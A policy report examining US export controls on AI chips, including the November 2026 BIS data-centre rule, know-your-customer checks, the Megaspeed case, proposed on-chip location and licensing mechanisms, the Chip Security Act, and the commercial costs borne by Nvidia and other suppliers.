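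Approved operators also had to report every six months which chips they had, how they were using them and who their customers were, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*. They had good reason to cooperate because they wanted more chips. But the programme was voluntary, so the government learned nothing from it about data centres that didn't apply. Three months later the AI Diffusion Rule turned the programme into the special status for large cloud companies.

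### The November 2026 rule

For years BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export. It said so in 2009 and again in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. An export meant sending goods, software or technology abroad, and a customer who rented a chip received none of these.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 keeps that position but makes it much less useful to Chinese companies. Its new section 744.24 regulates the chips that a data centre receives. Anyone who exports an AI chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. That is about 758 H100s, enough to train Google's Gemma 3 27B in three months. The same applies to customers from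 Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. BIS decides on applications case by case.

In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, and officials can infer it if a company ignored warning signs or deliberately avoided finding out. BIS also requires exporters and data centres to check whether their customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from embargoed countries.

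A customer counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in China. A Singaporean company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen is covered, while the Chinese branch of a German carmaker is not.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two connected buildings. Morrison Foerster explain that the total includes "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their work as a unified whole. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that links two data centres 83 kilometres apart and presents them to customers as one cluster. Two sites that only keep copies of each other's files are harder to classify.

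Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they risk losing access to more chips. An operator that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, even if someone else imported the chips.

The five countries that BIS considers at high risk of diversion are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters need a licence to send AI chips there, regardless of who the data centre's customers are or how small the order is. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The commerce secretary can add more countries, and BIS threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

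The rule appears to let Chinese companies rent chips in US data centres, because it covers only chips that cross a border, or that change hands or purpose abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access. The House has passed the bill, but the Senate has not.

### Four customers of one data centre

Suppose a Japanese company runs a large data centre in Japan and has ordered more AI chips. Japan isn't one of the five countries, so only section 744.24 matters. The table shows which of four customers would make a licence necessary.

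| Customer | TPP | Japanese parent | Chinese parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| University renting 200 H100s | 3.2 million | no | not by itself |
| Gaming cloud using 2,000 RTX 5090s | 13.4 million | no | yes |
| Start-up renting 64 H100s | 1.0 million | no | not by itself |
| Firm renting 1,000 H100s | 15.8 million | no | yes |

The data centre has to find out who owns the firm renting 1,000 H100s, because ownership affects whether a licence is needed. Even if the owner is Japanese, a licence may still be needed, because the rule also covers indirect access. If the firm sublets its chips to a company in Shenzhen, the data centre is serving a Chinese customer above the threshold.

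A Chinese cloud provider that only streams games would still need a check, because the rule's exemption for recommendation systems doesn't cover game streaming. With 2,000 RTX 4080s it wouldn't need one, since the exemption for gaming cards keeps them outside 3A090.

With a Chinese parent company, the start-up can rent 64 H100s without bringing the data centre near the threshold, but it would need a licence to buy even one.

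It is unclear whether the chips used by different Chinese customers count together towards the threshold. Four Chinese universities of this size would together use 12.7 million TPP, just over the threshold. BIS refers in one place to access by "an entity" and in another to access by "companies". Morrison Foerster advise operators to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which suggests that the customers' chips do count together. If so, the data centre has to identify its small Chinese customers too. A Japanese university can apparently let Chinese students use its chips, because the rule depends on where the institution has its headquarters.

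### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US prosecutors are investigating, buys Nvidia's chips and rents out their computing power. Its customers include Chinese companies that use chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Under BIS's old position, those rentals were not exports, but investigators suspect that some of the chips themselves went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

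AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026) gives a timeline of the official checks. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. Singapore has since confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia and possibly beyond. Malaysia is investigating too, and the US Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry.

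On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List. Nobody may send them anything covered by US export rules without a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. It did not say any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

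Identifying the customer would not have been enough to prevent this dispute. Nvidia knew Megaspeed well and still named it as an official cloud partner when the US blacklisted it, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). It is still unclear where the chips went and who ultimately benefited. To find out, officials need inspections, shipping records or perhaps chips that can report their location.

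Better customer records don't help much if a government is reluctant to act on them. Seventeen months passed between the site inspection and the listing, partly for political reasons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had acted late, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

### How well providers can know their users

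The main point in favour of the fourth premise is the size of the order. Renting 758 H100s for a year at $3 an hour each costs $20 million. The chips fill about 95 servers and draw roughly a megawatt. Egan and Heim note that customers usually have to negotiate an order this big with a sales team, which already checks that they can pay. A provider with a $20 million contract can also afford to find out who owns the customer.

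A determined customer can still hide its owners behind shell companies. Egan and Heim hoped that a US register of beneficial owners, due to start in 2024, would make this harder, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from it. Also, under the usual definition of a beneficial owner, if five investors each own 20% of a company and none clearly controls it, none has to appear in the records.

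Companies can also move their headquarters. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved to Singapore in 2025. A company that does this may really have left China, or it may have changed little except its address. BIS's demand that data centres look for Chinese control of any kind is a sensible response, but it means they have to judge who controls a customer instead of just checking its address.

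Resale makes users harder to identify because the provider may know only the reseller. Egan and Heim propose that providers ask about subletting, and the November rule covers indirect access, but both depend largely on each company in the chain answering honestly.

Customers can also stay below the threshold by splitting their rentals between providers, much as bank customers split deposits. Someone who rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers is below the threshold at every one. The 3,500 chips could do a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about three months if they were all in one place. Spreading the run over five sites would lose some efficiency and require five large contracts.

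Providers could catch this by comparing customer lists, but competitors who share such information may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance on what the law allows, and a technique called private set intersection. In one version, each company scrambles its list with a secret key, the companies exchange lists, and each scrambles the other's list with its own key. A name on both lists ends up with the same scrambled form, so the companies learn which customers they share and nothing about the rest. This works only if the customer gave both providers the same name or the same owners.

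Finding out what a customer is doing is harder still. Some providers offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data, and contracts often forbid them to look. Providers can see how many chips a customer uses, how the chips are connected and how much data passes between them. Chips that are training a large model together exchange results constantly, while chips answering users' questions mostly work in small groups. Egan and Heim treat such signs as a reason to ask the customer more questions. The signs aren't proof, so the exemption for recommendation systems depends heavily on what customers say about themselves.

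Critics also oppose the checks themselves on privacy grounds, as a step towards government surveillance of the cloud. Issues in Science and Technology replies that KYC covers customers' identities and not their data, and that similar duties for banks don't amount to surveillance of customers' finances. The first point is convincing, but the second is weaker because banks do report customers' transactions to the government. A scheme that applies only above $20 million a year affects few people's privacy, but the 2024 proposal would have put every foreign customer's details on file.

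A regulator then has to check that providers are vetting their customers. Egan and Heim report that the 2024 federal budget gave FinCEN $229 million, including money for 350 staff. BIS had about $191 million that year for all export controls. Egan and Heim also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, and the November rule applies from about a tenth of that size. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) also raises concerns about enforcement capacity.

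BIS has one advantage over FinCEN, which is that it can cut off the future chip supply of operators caught breaking the rules. Data centres need new chips every few years, and nearly all the best ones depend on American technology. Egan and Heim also recommend rewards for employees who report violations.

The premise holds fairly well for large customers that want to stay on good terms with their suppliers. It is much weaker for customers that hide their owners, and it fails for those that need only a few dozen chips. The November rule also doesn't try to identify every customer, so an American or British company can rent 10,000 H100s without any of these checks on its plans. That makes sense if the danger is China's military, but not if it is uncontrollable AI.

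### Objections from industry and host countries

BIS issued the rule as an "interim final" rule, which let it skip the usual notice and comment before the rule took effect (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule adds up chips across linked data centres. It also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. Operators who relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 have good reason to object if BIS now treats those rentals as violations.

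Supporters reply that the old position had become an obvious way around the controls. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". Advance notice would also have given Chinese companies time to sign contracts and data centres time to stock up on chips.

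A harder objection to answer is that customers may go elsewhere. Chinese customers turned away in Malaysia can rent Huawei chips at home, and others may prefer a provider that asks fewer questions. Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that if the United States acted alone, it could make American providers less attractive and over time weaken the country's lead. They wanted an international body for compute, modelled on the one that has set standards for banks' customer checks since 1989, but nobody has set one up. The November rule instead relies on America's control of the chip supply, which will work only while Chinese chips are much worse or much scarcer.

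The five countries complain that the exemption for American cloud companies is unfair. An American company can bring chips into Malaysia after some reporting, while a Malaysian company has to wait for a licence, even if all its customers are Malaysian. The exemption probably reduces the risk of diversion, because US authorities can investigate and punish an American company more easily. It also gives American companies an advantage in markets where local firms want to compete.

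Malaysia's public response has been cautious. It wants American chips and has little to gain from a public quarrel with BIS, which licenses them. Three days before BIS issued the rule, Malaysia's trade ministry said the country welcomed investment in data centres but would "not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", according to the Associated Press.

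## Controls built into the chip

A seller can check a customer thoroughly and still not know where the chips are a year later, which is the problem investigators now have with Megaspeed. Some researchers and members of Congress therefore want to use on-chip mechanisms, which are functions in a chip or its firmware (the software that controls the hardware directly) that report or limit how the chip is used.

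Location verification reports roughly where a chip is, metering and proof of training reveal what it has computed, and licences and link limits restrict what it can do. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms, not all of them inside the chip, by how close they are to use. "Near-term" means engineers could build the mechanism without basic research, "needs research" means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has a clear way to build it.

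| Mechanism | What it does | Readiness | Published cost figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | reports the chip's region | near-term, in software | from under $1 million in total to $12.5 million a year |
| Metering | counts the chip's operations | needs research | under 1% of the chip's area |
| Proof of training | shows how a developer trained a model | needs research | none |
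| Expiring licence | slows or stops a chip without a valid licence | needs research | under 1% of the chip's area |
| Guarantee processor | could do any of the above | needs research | 5–10% of the chip's cost, as an illustration |
| Link limit | keeps chips from forming large clusters | speculative | none |

### Finding a chip by how quickly it replies

Each H100 contains a secret key from the factory, and can use it to sign messages and prove which chip it is. To check the chip's location, a "landmark" server at a known address sends it a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it. The signature shows that the reply came from that chip, and because the number is new, nobody can have prepared the reply in advance. The server also measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and this signal has to go both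 ways. So

distance ≤ 300 km × reply time in milliseconds / 2.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in southern Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, or about 26 through optical fibre, where light travels a third slower.

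The chip may be much closer than 600 kilometres, though, because cables don't run straight, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. Every extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the limit. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them, but they still give a region, not an address. *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. An unsigned briefing, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, gives a median error of under 100 kilometres and notes that accuracy depends on how many landmarks are nearby. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always to show which side of a nearby border a chip is on.

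A fast reply is stronger evidence of a chip's location than a slow one, which may only mean that the network is busy. The chip's holder can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore describes this method as harder to falsify than GPS. GPS signals are also too weak to get through data centre walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive design, in which the systems in a data centre regularly confirm that their neighbours are still there. The seller would learn that the systems were together, but not where they were.

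### What location checks cost and what they would find

IAPS estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a larger IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million exported chips, that would be $2.50 to $12.50 per chip a year, or at most 0.05% of a $25,000 chip's price each year. Even a chip that spent a full second on a reply every hour would lose less than 0.03% of its time.

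Following up the results costs more, because a chip that doesn't reply may be in a warehouse, broken or in China, and someone has to go and check. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial". The report compares five kinds of method, including video inspections and inventory software, and concludes that only signal-delay checks and physical inspections are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios. Signal-delay checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario, according to Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with one of the researchers.

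CSET warns that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. It expects the checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but not to stop smuggling. Leads would be valuable given the scale of the problem. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. CSET recommends that one organisation keep track of where every chip should be, even after several resales, and that an independent company approved by BIS run the servers.

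Location verification can't show who is using a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes mandatory tracking, points out that a chip in Singapore could belong to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company. In the Megaspeed case, location checks could have helped show whether chips left South-East Asia, but not who rented the ones that stayed.

### Recording what a chip has computed

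The H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and the data passing over its links. Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them too weak to check on an owner who wants to cheat. A meter that governments could rely on would need protected circuits.

An inspector also has to know what the operations were for, which a count doesn't show. If a thousand chips report a total of 10²⁵ operations, they may have trained one model near the frontier, trained ten models with a tenth of the compute each, or run existing models to answer questions all year.

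Proof of training is meant to provide this. While a model trains, the chip's firmware regularly takes a snapshot of the parameters and stores a short fingerprint of it where the developer can't alter it. The developer later gives an inspector the snapshots, the data and the program. The inspector repeats a few randomly chosen sections of the run and checks that each one leads from one snapshot to the next. A three-month run with hourly snapshots has about 2,200 sections, so repeating 20 takes less than 1% of the original compute. Developers won't want to hand over their data and parameters, so one proposal is to do the checking on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Nobody has yet produced a protocol that is both efficient and provably secure.

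As part of confidential computing, the H100 can also sign a statement about the software it is running. Ansari thinks this is better suited to checking single GPUs than to proving what happened in a run on thousands of them.

### Licences that expire

An operating licence gives a chip an allowance, which falls as the chip works. The licensing authority renews the licence by sending a signed message, and the chip checks the signature before adding to the allowance. In a scheme from the research organisation RAND, a chip whose licence has expired runs at 1% of its normal speed. For an H100, that would be about 10 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, a sixteenth of the speed of an RTX 4090 gaming card. Intel has already sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, though a customer who wants an extra feature has much less reason to tamper with the chip than a smuggler does.

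A government can stop a smuggled chip from working without finding it, by refusing to renew its licence. The chip could still work until the licence expired, which could take up to a month with monthly licences. Daily licences would shorten that delay, but a failure at the licensing authority that lasted more than a day could then stop every chip in the world that depends on it.

James Petrie, a compute security researcher, has designed an off-switch made of thousands of small circuits. Each circuit controls an essential part of the chip and checks licences independently. A circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

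Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are more ambitious. A second processor, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and everything outside it and has access to all the data that goes in or out. It could count operations, confirm a location, produce proofs of training, or block work that breaks the rules. The parties to an agreement could change the rules later without replacing the chip. Trying to open the sealed enclosure around both processors would disable the chip.

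Rival countries would also have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each of two blocs could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock if their outputs didn't match. In their example, which is not an estimate, this duplication raises the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, or from $1,250 to $2,500 on a $25,000 chip. They also propose testing a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one in a thousand and a factory had produced 1,000 faulty devices, the chance of testing at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much a guarantee processor would slow the AI chip down.

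According to Ansari, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip metering, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to spread. The second delay depends on how fast the world's stock of chips grows. If the stock doubles every year, chips without the mechanism would still provide a sixteenth of total capacity after four years. Together, the two delays add up to five and a half to eight years. If algorithms became only twice as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would by then take between 4 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁴, and the old chips could train a great many such models.

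Even so, treaty designers rely heavily on such mechanisms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a registry of where chips are, four use on-chip verification, four use kill switches and three use expiring licences. The analysis leaves out gaming cards. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will be the hardest task as compute requirements fall, and on-chip mechanisms can't do much about chips made without them, including Huawei's.

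### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, concerns only the chip's location. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of the House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026. The act is now in the negotiated defence bill, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

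The committee's text would give the Commerce Department a year, up from 180 days in the original bill, to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips that can reliably show whether they have gone somewhere illegal. The department could accept signal-delay checks, regular audits at the customer's site, or certificates from an American company that it still controls the chips. If it accepted only audits and certificates, the Act wouldn't require anything new on the chips.

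Exporters would also have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* exempts chips not marketed for AI data centres, so it would not cover gaming cards. The department could require stronger mechanisms later, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation.

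Under a clause in the July 2025 draft, nobody may interpret the Act as telling the department to require a mechanism that limits what a chip can do, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a set area). The clause stops the department from using this Act to demand a kill switch, but it doesn't stop a company from adding one or a later Congress from requiring one. It is therefore narrower than the explicit ban on kill switches that the CAIS Action Fund describes. Critics had some reason to be suspicious, because the bill as introduced also ordered a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work.

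Some people who support the Act's aim think it is too weak. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls for "periodic" inspections. Nuclear inspectors rely on surprise visits because an operator who knows the date can move things beforehand. The objection is sound for audits and is one reason to prefer automatic checks that can happen at any time.

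### Nvidia between Washington and Beijing

In 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Accounts of the industry's position on whether tracking is possible also conflict. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that of course they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his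 account. Researchers had already demonstrated signal-delay checks on H100s.

In December 2025 Nvidia also announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). In his written evidence to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang describes it as technology to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", and adds that no company can stop smuggling alone. Dorsey notes that customers choose whether to use Nvidia's location monitoring. Smugglers have no reason to switch it on, though honest customers can use it to show that their chips are where they should be.

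When China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches and said that building them in would be a mistake. It therefore has to persuade the American government that it can trace its chips, and persuade foreign buyers, some of whom may otherwise go elsewhere, that nobody can switch them off. Nvidia could keep both promises with a location check, but not with a licence that disables the chip when it expires.

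### Back doors and the Clipper chip

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law compares the Act to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data. The chip had a deliberate backdoor for law enforcement. Officials said the chip was secure, but in 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the backdoor. Only one commercial phone used the chip, and the government's support for it collapsed. The Center fears that a compulsory feature in AI chips could have a similar flaw. American hospitals, companies and military units use the same chips that Nvidia exports, so the flaw could expose them too. The Center also expects extra components to use power and slow the chips down.

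The CAIS Action Fund replies that the Clipper chip let the government read private communications, while a location check doesn't reveal what a chip is computing. The check could use software and security features that Nvidia already sells, and companies would hold the data and tell the government only about suspected diversion or tampering.

The reply is mostly convincing for location checks. Any extra software can have flaws, but a failed location check would at worst give false reports or reveal where AI chips are, which would interest spies. The Center's worries about extra components and slower chips apply poorly to a software update and much better to licences and guarantee processors. A flaw in either of these, or a government that abused its power, could disable thousands of chips at once, including some that might be running a hospital's systems. Petrie and his colleagues suggest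 requiring a majority of a chosen group of governments to approve restrictions, which would guard against abuse by one country but not against a design flaw.

Hoefer's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that Congress should instead focus on vetting customers and supervising resellers. These measures are useful, but a reseller that looks honest can still pass chips on after the sale. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues for the Act, though GeoComply sells location checks and could profit from it. CNAS (2025), the think tank behind the estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, wants software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China. This could also help buyers. A Malaysian company that now has to wait for a licence would have a stronger case for quick approval if BIS could confirm every week that its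 earlier chips were still in Malaysia.

### Whether hardware can block AI and leave other work alone

Location checks apply whatever a chip is used for. A more selective mechanism would let a chip render games or forecast the weather but not train a large AI model. Nvidia tried something similar in February 2021, when it released the RTX 3060 gaming card with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and halved its speed. Nvidia wanted to keep the cards for gamers and sell miners a separate product. In May it extended the limiter to newly made versions of other cards.

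Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognise because each attempt read 8,192 bytes from random places in a table of more than 4 gigabytes, with little arithmetic in between. The RTX 3060 can read 360 gigabytes a second, enough for 44 million attempts, and the limiter cut that rate to about 22 million. Games use memory differently, so they ran at full speed. Mining on the new cards became less profitable, but cards stayed scarce and expensive through 2021. Miners recovered the lost speed in stages and had regained all of it by the spring of 2022.

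AI would be harder for a limiter to detect than Ethereum mining was, because Ethereum's rules fixed the calculation that every miner had to do, while AI developers change their programs constantly. Other programs also use the same arithmetic as AI. Materials scientists multiply large matrices, sometimes on the same tensor cores at the same precision, and so do games that generate pixels with a neural network.

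Power use doesn't distinguish AI training from climate simulation either. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used an average of about 150 kilowatts, and a climate simulation on similar hardware could use as much. Ansari found no published figures on how often someone monitoring power use would mistake one for the other.

Software that combines several signals does better. In one test, where users weren't trying to hide anything, it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from power, network traffic, memory use and how busy the chips were. Even that accuracy would cause trouble for scientists if chips slowed down automatically whenever the software detected training. Suppose a computing centre runs 10,000 jobs, of which 500 are AI training, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would correctly slow 475 of the training jobs and wrongly slow 475 of the other 9,500,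 so half the jobs it slowed would not be AI training.

Even a chip that recognized AI perfectly couldn't distinguish training a weather model from training one that helps with cyberattacks, because both use the same arithmetic. It can only measure amounts, such as the number of operations or the traffic between chips. One proposal would limit links outside an approved group of chips to 1 gigabyte per second. Chips training a billion-parameter model have to exchange 4 gigabytes at each step, which would then take four seconds instead of a hundredth of a second. Large simulations also need fast links, and Ansari found no study of which limit would stop frontier training without stopping these simulations.

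Permanent limits, such as the H20's reduced computing speed, are simpler, but they slow a physicist's matrix calculations as much as an AI company's. A licence could give the physicist a larger allowance if someone checked who the physicist was and what the chips were for.

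## What chip controls have cost so far

The fifth premise of the case for chip controls is that their benefits exceed their costs. The benefits are hard to put a price on, because they depend on how dangerous AI becomes and who controls it. The costs are easier to trace, in company accounts, share prices and the prices that Chinese buyers pay. There are six main kinds:

| Cost | Example | Who bears it first |
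|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | a Chinese company buys from Huawei instead of Nvidia | chip companies |
| Lost research | a chip company drops a project that those sales would have funded | chip companies, later their customers |
| Compliance | lawyers, ownership checks, laboratory tests | exporters and data centres |
| Delay | a chip waits months for a licence while faster ones come out | sellers and buyers |
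| Retaliation | China restricts exports of a metal | whoever needs the metal |
| Losses to buyers | higher prices and slower work | companies and universities that can't get chips |

Some of these costs are transfers, in which one company loses what another gains. Suppose a Chinese company would have paid Nvidia $25,000 for a chip, but instead buys an equally good one from a South Korean company at the same price. Nvidia loses $25,000 in sales and the Korean company gains the same amount. If the Korean chip does only 80% as much work, the buyer also loses a fifth of the value, which is a loss to the whole economy because nobody gains it. An American official may care about the transfer as well as the overall loss, since the transfer takes sales from an American company.

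A company also loses less than the full value of a lost sale, because it saves the cost of making the goods. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs, so losing a $25,000 sale costs it roughly $19,000. If it has already made the chip and can't sell it to anyone else, it loses the other $6,000 too.

### Write-downs and sales at Nvidia and AMD

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. In its results for the quarter to April, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20s in stock and for supplies it had already agreed to buy. The charge was smaller than the $5.5 billion it had first warned of, because it could reuse some of the materials. Nvidia also reported that it had been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one. Adding the charge to these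 sales figures would count some chips twice, once at what they cost to make and once at the price Nvidia hoped to get.

AMD took a charge of about $800 million in the following quarter for the MI308, its own chip for China. It reversed about $360 million of that at the end of the year, after receiving licences and starting to sell the chip there. A write-down is an estimate of a loss, and later sales can reduce it.

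Nvidia's sales in China hardly recovered after the US eased its export controls. H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*. A year later, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from the H200 and related chips, about 2% of its revenue for the quarter. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, then said that Nvidia had stopped these shipments but didn't explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

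Huang had put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift, a site that summarises earnings calls. This is better read as what Nvidia might sell if neither the US nor China restricted sales than as the amount Nvidia is losing to the controls, which is how their critics often treat it. Even at the 2026 rate of $2.4 billion a quarter, the sales that both governments allowed were only about a fifth of that $50 billion.

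### Whether Nvidia can sell the same chips elsewhere

Defenders of the controls argue that when chips are sold out, a chip that doesn't go to China goes to another buyer, so the chipmaker loses very little. Critics usually assume that the sale is lost. Who is right depends on whether the chipmaker could have made more chips.

Suppose a company charges $30,000 per chip. Chinese customers want 20,000 chips a year and everyone else wants 110,000. The table shows what a complete ban on sales to China costs at three levels of production.

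| Chips it can make | Sales without a ban | Sales with a ban | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | none |
| 120,000 | 120,000 | 110,000 | $300 million |
| 150,000 | 130,000 | 110,000 | $600 million |

Even in the first row, the ban has a small cost. Without it, customers would compete harder for the 100,000 chips, and Nvidia could raise its price. If it could charge 5% more, the ban would cost it $150 million a year. Its other customers would save that amount, so the money would go from Nvidia's shareholders to companies like Microsoft and Meta.

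In late 2025 Nvidia's position was close to the first row. TrendForce reported that cloud GPUs were sold out. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported that data-centre chip sales to China were "essentially nil", yet Nvidia's total revenue rose 62% in a year to a record $57 billion. By October 2026 it had doubled. secwatch.observer reports that Nvidia expects $130 billion in revenue in the next quarter, none of it from data-centre processors in China.

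Nvidia might have grown even faster without the controls, so its fast growth doesn't prove that it lost nothing. The shortage is better evidence, but it depends on what is in short supply. VectorShift's summary lists power, financing, memory and chip manufacturing as limits on supply. If memory or manufacturing is the bottleneck, Nvidia can sell a chip that China doesn't get to an American customer. But if American data centres have run out of electricity, that customer can't power the chip. China has plenty of electricity, so the controls would then cost Nvidia a sale.

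The argument also fails for chips that Nvidia has already made to Chinese specifications. Few American customers want an H20, which has 15% of an H100's computing speed. In the quarter after the write-down, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, far less than the $8 billion in sales it had expected to lose.

The H200 licences complicate the sold-out argument. Nvidia had to certify to BIS that its H200 sales to China wouldn't come at the expense of American customers. If the certificates are accurate, the H200s for China are extra output, and losing those sales costs the full amount, as in the third row. If they are inaccurate, Nvidia was selling chips or capacity to China that American customers wanted. The newer Blackwell and Rubin chips may also be sold out while there is spare capacity for the older H200.

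The first row becomes less realistic over several years, because companies build factories when they expect more orders. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. It would presumably have ordered more if it had dependable access to China, and its suppliers would have expanded further. So the defenders' argument is strong for the sales Nvidia missed in 2025 and 2026, but weaker for a ten-year ban.

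### What happened to other American suppliers

Unlike Nvidia, most exporters don't have a queue of customers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured what happened to American suppliers when BIS put their Chinese customers on its lists of restricted companies. It combined those lists with a database of companies' suppliers. Its analysis of share prices covers 250 cases between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers.

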